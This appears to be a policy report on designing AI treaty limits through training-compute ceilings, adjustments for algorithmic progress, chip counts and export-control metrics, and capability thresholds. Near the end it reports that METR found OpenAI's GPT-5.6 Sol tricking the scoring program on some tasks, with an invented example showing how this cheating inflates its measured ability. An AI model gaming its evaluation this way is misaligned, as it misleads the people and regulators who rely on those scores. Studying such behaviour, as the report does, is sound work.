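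### Training compute against the six tests

The main advantage of counting operations is that a government can apply a limit before a large training run starts, because developers must plan and reserve their chips long in advance. Counting operations also gives inspectors something physical to check, as counting missile silos did.

Training operations are only a rough measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about five months before it. A ceiling set between the two amounts would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. OpenAI has not published either figure, so the estimate could be wrong, but a shift towards reinforcement learning on a smaller model would explain the drop. MIRI evidently had this kind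 of gain in mind when it set a separate limit on further training of existing models, ten times lower than the limit on new ones.

A party can also gain strength after training by using more operations to run the model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as many, and on many problems it will do better. A hundred million of these long answers would use about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice MIRI's ceiling for training, and none of it would count toward the ceiling unless the developer used the answers to train a model.

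Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a trained model could already cause a catastrophe through ordinary use, governments would also have to control use, with more invasive checks. They also note early signs that AI progress depends less on large training runs than it did, and warn that delay could make their proposed agreement ineffective.

The ceiling would also affect countries unequally. A country whose companies had already trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP could keep them, while a country that started late could never train its own. Publicly released models would reduce this inequality, since anyone can download gpt-oss-120B. The leading country could lose its advantage, because its rivals could catch up while the ceiling held it back. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

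### One run or a party's total

MIRI's ceiling limits the size of each training run but not how many runs a country may do, although the governing body could refuse to approve them. The Washington treaty limited both the size of each battleship and the total tonnage of each fleet, and an AI treaty could combine limits in the same way.

A country that ran 100,000 H100s at half their peak speed for a year would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table compares a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run with an annual total of 10²⁶ FLOP.

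| Rule | Largest possible run | Most runs of 10²⁴ in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | about 1,560 |
| 10²⁴ per run | 10²⁴ | about 1,560 |
| 10²⁶ a year in total | 10²⁶ | 100 |
| Both limits | 10²⁴ | 100 |

If only the per-run limit applied, the country could finish a permitted run every five and a half hours. It could try hundreds of designs and keep the best, which is how developers discover better methods. If only the annual total applied, it could use the whole total on one run a hundred times larger than MIRI would allow.

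Whether to cap each training run or a country's total depends on what the parties fear. If they fear that a single model will become too capable for anyone to control, they need a limit on each run, because a hundred small models may not add up to one dangerous one. If they fear that a rival will get ahead, the total matters more, though it is an incomplete measure because a country's strength in AI also depends on how many copies of its models it can run.

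The two limits need different counting rules. The Commission leaves out failed runs and experiments because they add nothing to the finished model. A ceiling on the total would have to include them, since a country would use its spare compute for them. It would also have to include very small runs. A thousand runs of 10²¹ FLOP add up to 10²⁴, and each one is below the level at which MIRI would start monitoring.

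Neither limit applies to the chips. If the country in the example left the agreement, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in place could make breakout too fast for other countries to respond. They estimate that if governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding the infrastructure might take a decade or more, but they chose the milder plan so that people could keep using existing models.

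## Adjusting an AI cap for better algorithms

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP limits the arithmetic that goes into a training run, but developers keep finding ways to get a better model out of the same arithmetic. They change the model's design, choose its training text more carefully or improve the way they adjust its parameters. Researchers combine the amount of arithmetic and the quality of the methods in one quantity, called effective compute:

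effective compute = FLOP × gᵗ

Here g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years since a chosen base year. If g is 3, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the base year has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because a developer using the base year's methods would have needed about that many operations to train an equally good model.

### Estimating the yearly gain

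The simplest way to find g is to hold the result fixed and measure how fast the number of operations needed to reach it falls. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, started from AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognizes objects in photographs. By 2019 the best design reached the same accuracy with 44 times fewer operations, so the number needed had halved every 16 months. The measured gain was sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

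Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for language models, using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that a model's error depends on its number of parameters P and training tokens D:

error = A / Pᵅ + B / Dᵝ

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and better methods act like a steady yearly increase in P and D. Training takes about 6 × P × D operations, so the two increases multiply. For example, if effective parameters and effective tokens each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. The central estimate for the total was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This estimate corresponds to a g of 2.7, usually rounded to 3, and covers only pre-training.

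Another method is to hold compute fixed and measure how much ability rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on one scale using their scores on 38 standard tests. On that scale, GPT-5 is 0.56 above GPT-4.5. Among models of different sizes trained by the same recipe, ten times as many operations added about 0.39. The best models gained about 0.3 a year more than their extra compute explained, which is the gain expected from six times as many operations, so g is about 6. However, the 0.39 figure comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two of them give a g of 4 or 5 and the third gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

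The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement. For each of several score levels, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median of the lines gives a g of 16, and an average weighted by how much he trusted each line gives almost 60. His overall guess is 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

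The individual lines range from 2 to about 30,000, partly because an inefficient model can set the starting point, as *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* acknowledges. Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the levels, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, although training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. A critic in the comments added that newer models are more likely to have been trained toward the benchmarks, and that some score well by using more compute when they answer. But he agreed that 3 was too low.

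Scher measured how quickly other developers catch up with an existing ability. Catching up is easier than pushing ahead, because a developer can use distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation does not let a developer surpass the best existing model. A drafter who wants to stop dangerous abilities from spreading should therefore look at the catch-up rate, and one who fears a model more capable than any that exists should look at the slower rate at the frontier. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch essay, puts g at about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

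### A fixed cap after three years

The table shows what these rates would do to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, with the year of signing as the base year.

| Yearly gain | Effective compute of a legal run after three years | FLOP cap that would cancel the gain in year three | Time until that cap falls to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
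| 16 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 years |

At the lowest rate, a legal training run would be equivalent to more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within three years, and at the middle rate it would also pass the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. The last row uses a catch-up rate, so it overstates what a developer could do beyond the best existing model.

The last column matters for enforcement because MIRI would start monitoring runs only at 10²². A cap lowered to keep pace with better methods would soon fall below that level, to run sizes that inspectors had agreed not to monitor.

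### Writing the cap in effective compute

A treaty could set its ceiling in effective compute, so that the limit in actual FLOP falls as algorithms improve. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁴ effective FLOP and a developer plans a run of 10²³ actual FLOP two years after signing. If g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, is 3, the run counts as 9 × 10²³ and is legal. If g is 6, it counts as 3.6 × 10²⁴ and is banned. Both values of g come from published studies, so someone would have to choose between them.

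If the treaty applied one value of g to everyone, it would amount to a FLOP cap that falls every year. Counting effective compute adds something beyond that only if each developer gets its own factor, and developers' algorithms differ. The Epoch essay acknowledges that the 2024 study incorrectly treated all laboratories as equally good at any given time, and it cites a critic who thinks the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

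An inspector could find a developer's own factor by having it train small models with its current method and with the base-year method, then comparing the compute each method needs to reach the same score. The developer would have to reveal its data as well as its recipe, since Epoch's author thinks better data accounts for most of the gain. Both are among a company's most valuable secrets, and an inspectorate that collected them could leak the methods the treaty was meant to contain. Secrecy about armour and guns was one reason combat scores were a poor basis for a treaty on tanks.

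The test would be easy to game. A developer could hold back its best method until the test was over, or tune the base-year method carefully to make the new one look less impressive. Hernandez and Brown often found that one change to the training schedule raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

Small tests can mislead even when nobody cheats. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor above 20,000, although the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. Other improvements help about equally at every size, or hardly at all. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold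 gain at large scale, and that multi-query attention, a later change to it, gives no gain in training. A factor measured on a small test run therefore can't simply be applied to a large one.

This dependence on size helps a drafter, because a cap that keeps runs small also prevents the gains that appear only in large ones. The table may therefore overstate the erosion, but nobody has run the experiments that would show by how much.

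### Lowering a FLOP cap on a schedule

The parties could instead write a falling FLOP cap into the treaty, for example 10²⁴ in the first year and a third of the previous year's cap each year after. SALT II lowered its launcher ceiling on a date fixed in advance, though by only 150 launchers. The negotiators would set the schedule once, and the parties would disclose no more than under a fixed cap.

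The schedule would be wrong if methods improved faster or slower than it assumes. If the cap falls threefold a year and methods improve sixfold, a legal run after three years is equivalent to one at 8 times the original ceiling. If methods improve sixteenfold, it is equivalent to one at about 150 times the ceiling. If progress stops, the cap ends up 27 times stricter than the parties intended. A cautious drafter might lower the cap sixteenfold a year, but then 16 H100s could reach the year-three limit in about four hours, on MIRI's estimate of their speed.

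Developers would also hurry to finish their largest runs before each reduction, and under an agreement like MIRI's they could keep using those models afterwards. The agreement's separate limit of 10²³ on further training of existing models would have to fall on the same schedule, or training old models further would become the easiest way around the new cap.

This is probably the best way to write the number, mainly because everyone can calculate the limit before signing. But it needs a way to correct the rate.

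### Letting a body revise the cap

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limit. The panel would lower it when a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model used. The paper also recommends a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. To allow quick revision, it follows the example of the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission change its threshold without full parliamentary approval.

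The EU AI Act's threshold is a filter meant to catch only the leading models, so it has to rise as those models use more compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act has no automatic formula for updates, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ because training runs have grown so much. A ceiling meant to prevent a dangerous ability has to fall instead, as that ability takes less compute to reach.

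A panel would need each developer's training compute and test scores, which reveal much less than its training recipe would. But Ansari points out that current rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Under a plain cap, a developer has a reason to report too little compute. If the cap falls as models become more efficient, the developer also has a reason to report too much. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP could claim 9 × 10²³, stay under the cap and hide the improvement. Counting chips wouldn't expose the lie, because it gives only the maximum number of operations a run could have used. The company could also deliberately score badly on the tests or keep the model secret.

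Even honestly reported data can mislead a panel. A rule that lowered the cap automatically would have cut it about tenfold in the week between the releases of Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some human judgement is necessary, so the outcome depends on who votes. A party benefits from every delay if its developers lead in efficiency. Letting the scheduled reduction go ahead unless the panel votes to stop it would help, because a deadlock would no longer leave the cap unchanged.

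### Chips outside the monitored sites

Better algorithms force governments to lower the cap at monitored sites, but they also make dangerous training possible on hardware that nobody monitors. Lowering the cap at exactly the right speed would not solve this second problem, which Barnett (2026) describes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper. In the paper's extreme case, a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governments can then no longer control AI by controlling compute.

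The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If g is 6, a year of work on the same chips three years later would have an effective compute of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Offsetting that growth by lowering the chip limit would mean cutting it from 16 to fewer than three after one year and to less than one after two. If g is 3, the limit would fall below one chip after about two and a half years.

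These figures show that changing the FLOP cap can't deal with the danger, because inspectors would never see the runs. We can't tell from them when the danger would arrive.

### Restricting the research itself

The remaining option is to keep g close to 1 by restricting research into better methods, as MIRI's draft does. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits of this kind. Nobody would have to supply a yearly number, but governments would have to decide which research to ban.

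A cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress to some extent, since researchers need chips for their experiments. In an earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips, which 16 H100s could repeat in about 40 minutes. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no compute. About half would have been possible even if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight H100s.

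The study counts only published experiments. It leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that ideas hold in large models, so a strict cap would probably slow progress more than the count suggests. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully. The compute used for a typical improvement was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the median could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Caps might then slow research more, but the half done with very little compute is still a large share.

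Enforcing a ban on research therefore requires tracking people as well as chips. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He thinks this is feasible partly because few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret program. Each state would have to disclose who its leading researchers are and what they do, and might have to open classified programs to a rival's inspectors.

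Researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, or describe work on general efficiency as work on a permitted medical model. If AI systems learned to do the research, tracking human researchers would achieve much less. Mistakes would also be nearly permanent because, unlike chips, a method can't be sealed away once people know it.

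## Capping AI by the number and power of chips

A government can count, lock up or destroy AI chips, but not training methods. Chips are a stock of capacity, like centrifuges, and their owner can use them to train new models or run existing ones.

Few companies can make AI chips. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), each export-controlled nuclear dual-use good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory.

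### Weighing chips by their speed

Counting chips has the same weakness as counting tanks. This table compares three generations of Nvidia chips, using rounded figures from the company's specifications.

| Chip | Released | Operations per second on 16-bit numbers | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 trillion | about 5,000 | 0.3 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 trillion | 15,840 | 1 |
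| B200 | 2024 | 2,500 trillion | 40,000 | 2.5 |

A country that reached a ceiling of 100,000 chips with A100s could replace them all with B200s and have eight times the capacity. The parties might also disagree about what counts as one chip, since a B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package.

TPP, or total processing performance, is the rating in American export controls. MIRI's draft agreement uses it too and gives this formula:

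TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. The formula doubles this number because each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels that advantage. An H100 does 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It does about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives about the same TPP. The formula excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

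An H100-equivalent is 15,840 TPP (total processing performance), so anyone can convert a mixed stock of chips into a single total. Unlike a quality score for tanks, TPP measures only processing speed. It leaves out how fast a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips, both of which matter for AI.

### The A800 and the H800

The United States has been trying out chip metrics since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered chips that had both a processing power of at least 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and fast connections to other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the minimum connection speed as 600 gigabytes per second.

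The second test made sense because large training runs spread a model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But the rule applied only to chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by selling chips that met only one. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with slower connections than the H100 but the same TPP, which was more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

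Limiting connection speed turned out to be a weak restriction. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using careful programming to work around the slow links. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training run used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling they propose.

### Performance density and the H20

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and made a TPP of 4,800 enough by itself to restrict a chip. Under that rule alone, companies could have sold several smaller chips in place of one large one. The bureau also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to counter this kind of workaround, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

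| TPP | Performance density | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Yes |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Yes |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Yes, in a second tier |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Yes, in a second tier |

The second-tier limits appear in Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. Splitting the design into two chips of 2,400 TPP and 400 square millimetres each leaves the density at 6, so the rule covers both. The rule would not cover four chips of 1,200 TPP each, because its minimum is 1,600, but a customer would have to connect four times as many chips to do the same work.

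The rules still allowed Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. Its TPP is about 2,370, just below the 2,400 limit, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, just below the 3.2 limit. Nvidia kept the chip large and switched off most of its computing power, but gave it faster memory than the H100 has.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,840 | about 2,370 | about 15,840 |
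| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, and it often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. To produce each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes in a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. For a single user, an H100 could then produce at most 48 tokens a second and an H20 at most 57, although the H20 can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second. Operators can ease this memory limit by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Even so, the H20 was much better at running models than its total processing performance (TPP) suggests.

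In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license for the H20, this time citing the chip's memory and connection bandwidth. That summer it let Nvidia resume sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

### National allowances in TPP

The closest thing to a national chip ceiling so far was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Eighteen allies could buy American AI chips freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none. Most other countries each got an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington.

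Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s, did not count toward the allowance. This exemption spared universities and small companies a license application, but it also meant that thirty buyers ordering the maximum could import more in one year than their country's whole three-year allowance.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It said the rule burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries placed in a second tier. Because the rule was withdrawn so early, nobody knows whether officials could have kept an accurate running total. The complaint about tiers concerned how the United States had divided up the allowances, and TPP would have worked just as well if every country's allowance had been equal.

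### H200 sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, set the terms. The bureau, which had presumed that it would refuse such licenses, now considers each application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

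By that point the bureau was fitting the limits to existing chips, much as the Washington negotiators had taken their cruiser limit from an existing British class. The MI325X, the stronger of the two chips, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000. Adding memory bandwidth also closed the gap that had let the H20 through. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is roughly right for TPP, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 20 percent higher.

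The rule also caps exports of a product to China at half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. The bureau's introduction states this limit in shipments, and the legal text states it in TPP. The two are equivalent for a single chip model but could differ if one application covered several models.

If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send 500,000 to China. Those chips would total 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the allowance that most countries would have had under the 2025 rule. The limit grows with American purchases, and each product has its own limit, so these limits set no ceiling on China's total.

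The seller must also certify that its exports will not delay American orders, and must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory size and connection speed. A treaty could use the same procedure, because a laboratory can measure all four without knowing how the buyer will use the chips.

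### Speed limits in treaty proposals

Export controls limit what one country sells, but a treaty would have to cover the chips each party already owns and makes. MIRI's draft sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. A larger group of chips counts as a "covered chip cluster" if the chips are in one place, work together over a network, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second between their servers. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would qualify.

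Governments would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities and register them. The register would give each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The draft sets no ceiling on a country's total, but its governing council could limit the number of chips made each year.

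A limit on production would also need to be set in TPP. A country that owned a million H100s and replaced them one for one with B200s as they wore out would end up with the computing power of 2.5 million H100s.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI treaty. They distinguish limits on total operations (FLOP) from limits on speed (FLOP per second), and mention TPP as an alternative. Three proposals limit speed: MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts each of these limits into a number of H100 chips doing 16-bit arithmetic.

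| Proposal | Monitoring or license required above | Banned above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 16 H100s | No speed limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s |

A limit on computing speed restricts the size of a training run only if inspectors also watch how long the chips run. At the speed MIRI assumes, 100 H100s would reach its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, 1,000 in 12 days, and 10,000 in 28 hours. According to Ansari, a 2023 US executive order asked for reports only on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking. That was about 6,000 times MIRI's threshold for cluster speed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

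Scher and colleagues considered other measures, such as memory, but decided that speed matters most. That is defensible for a limit on training, but a party could shift its strength into memory. Under a ceiling of 15.84 million TPP, it could own either 1,000 H100s or about 6,700 H20s. The H20s would have eight times as much total memory bandwidth but cost far more to buy and power. A country that mainly wanted to run models might accept the expense. A second ceiling on memory bandwidth would prevent this shift, and the American rule of 2026 suggests that such a ceiling is practical.

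### Hidden, idle and consumer chips

Counting new chips is easier than finding those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers were able to trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others with more work, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

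Satellites would help only with large sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs more cooling equipment than is normal for a building its size. At 1,000 chips the equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One automated search of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, MIRI's threshold of 16 chips is about 1/600 of the size satellites can reliably find, so checking compliance would depend on sales records, informants and inspections.

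Consumer chips are hard to define. The 2023 export rule exempts chips that makers neither design nor market for data centers, provided their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, at about 4,700. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. MIRI's draft counts any hardware that can do AI work, whatever its purpose, so 48 RTX 4090s in one building are a covered cluster.

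MIRI's draft counts older chips in proportion to their speed, so an A100 adds about a third as much as an H100, but its definition excludes chips made by methods older than the 28-nanometre generation. Idle chips count in full, as do broken and surplus ones until inspectors certify that their owner has destroyed them. This is stricter than New START, which did not count stored warheads, but a stored chip could be running again within days.

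Inspectors would not monitor small groups of chips, so a country could keep 15,000 H100s unmonitored by putting 15 in each of 1,000 offices. The draft forbids governments from splitting up clusters to evade the rule, but inspectors would have to show that the split was deliberate. Chips spread out like this are poor for training large models because they exchange data slowly, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that methods for training over slow connections are improving.

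### Limiting use as well as training

Unlike a limit on training operations, a ceiling on chips also restricts how many copies of a model a country can run. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s and runs a model at 10 percent of their peak speed. If the model has 100 billion parameters and needs two operations per parameter to produce each token, the country could produce about 50 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about a million copies at once, each working at 50 tokens a second. Halving the number of chips would halve the number of copies, however well the developers had trained the model.

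A ceiling on chips closes a gap left by a ceiling on training, but it has drawbacks. The same chips can translate documents, help doctors read scans, or support military planning and cyberattacks, and a limit on total processing performance (TPP) counts them the same way whatever their use. A country at its ceiling could also stop serving its customers and put every chip into one training run.

Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to check what the chips are doing. One of their ideas is to limit connection speed, as the 2022 export rule tried to do. Training currently needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could allow only slow cables in a facility that serves customers. This should work better than it did with the A800, because the links could be far slower and inspectors would be on site to check them. But reinforcement learning blurs the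 distinction between training and running a model, since much of its computing goes into having a model write answers that developers later use to train it. The owner could generate the answers on chips with slow cables, then send them to a faster cluster elsewhere for training.

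## Capping AI by what systems can do

Governments worry about what a finished model can do, and limits on chips and training operations are proxies for that. A treaty could instead limit capabilities directly, for example by banning any model that can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Nobody would have to adjust this ceiling when algorithms improved, and it would not restrict a hospital's use of chips. It would also cover a small model that had learned its skills from a large one, which a count of training operations can miss.

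The main objection to capping abilities is that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which led MIRI to propose capping training operations instead. Late discovery matters more for a model than for a battleship, because an overweight battleship was still only one ship, while a finished model is a file that someone can copy or steal. Developers are also more likely to break a limit on abilities by accident than a limit on operations.

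One partial remedy is to test the model during training, for example each time the number of operations doubles, and to stop training if the model comes close to the limit. Regulators could use training compute as a first filter to decide which runs need this. But Alaga and Schuett pointed out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models grow, so a model might show no sign of an ability at one test and be well past the limit at the next. Better tools can also add abilities after the last test.

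### Capability levels inside companies

AI companies already define levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. The table paraphrases two from OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks and two from the rules on chemical and biological weapons at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws |
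| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help skilled groups to make new weapons far more destructive than any past catastrophe |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development if the model is at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the level on 1 September and began offering the model to selected customers two days later. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities. The Critical level changed who could use Astra and how, but OpenAI still finished and sold it.

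In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. The two findings are close, and other experts might have put the boundary between them elsewhere. A company can use words like "significantly" because it applies them to its own models and can choose to be cautious, but under a treaty two rival governments would apply them to each other's models.

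The American government has already restricted models because of what they can do. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials had found abilities similar to those that led to the Anthropic restrictions. A government can restrict its own companies' models without publishing a score, but it would have to show another country some evidence.

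Alaga and Schuett proposed that whenever a model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause certain work and the other developers would be told so that they could pause too. This would work only if competitors accepted the test result.

### One model, several scores

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

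Cheating can change the result a lot. In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person ten hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 32, and gets through the other 28 by tricking the scoring program.

| How the scorer treats the 28 cheating attempts | Success rate | Is the horizon at least ten hours? |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% | No |
| Leaves them out | 56% | Yes |
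| As successes | 68% | Yes |

Each method is defensible. A customer who wants honest work would count cheating as failure, but a drafter who fears that models will get around human controls might consider successful cheating the more worrying result. A 40-hour ceiling would allow GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's lowest estimate and ban it under the other two. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at the doubling time of about four months given in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR did not consider the estimates robust, which is a good reason not to put any of them in a treaty.

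A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. GPT-6 Astra, on the day of its release in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the program that presents the puzzles and handles the model's memory of earlier steps. With another harness, which used memory features designed by OpenAI, it scored 99.9 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses the lower score to compare models because every developer's models can be tested that way. But a government that fears a model would want the higher score, because it cares about the most anyone can get the model to do.

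START I solved a similar problem by crediting each missile type with the most throw-weight it had shown in a flight test. A treaty could likewise credit each model with its best score under any harness. However, a missile's record changes only when its owner tests it again, while anyone with access to a model can write a better harness and raise its score. A company could therefore go over the limit from one week to the next without doing anything, and if it had published the model's parameters, it could not take them back.

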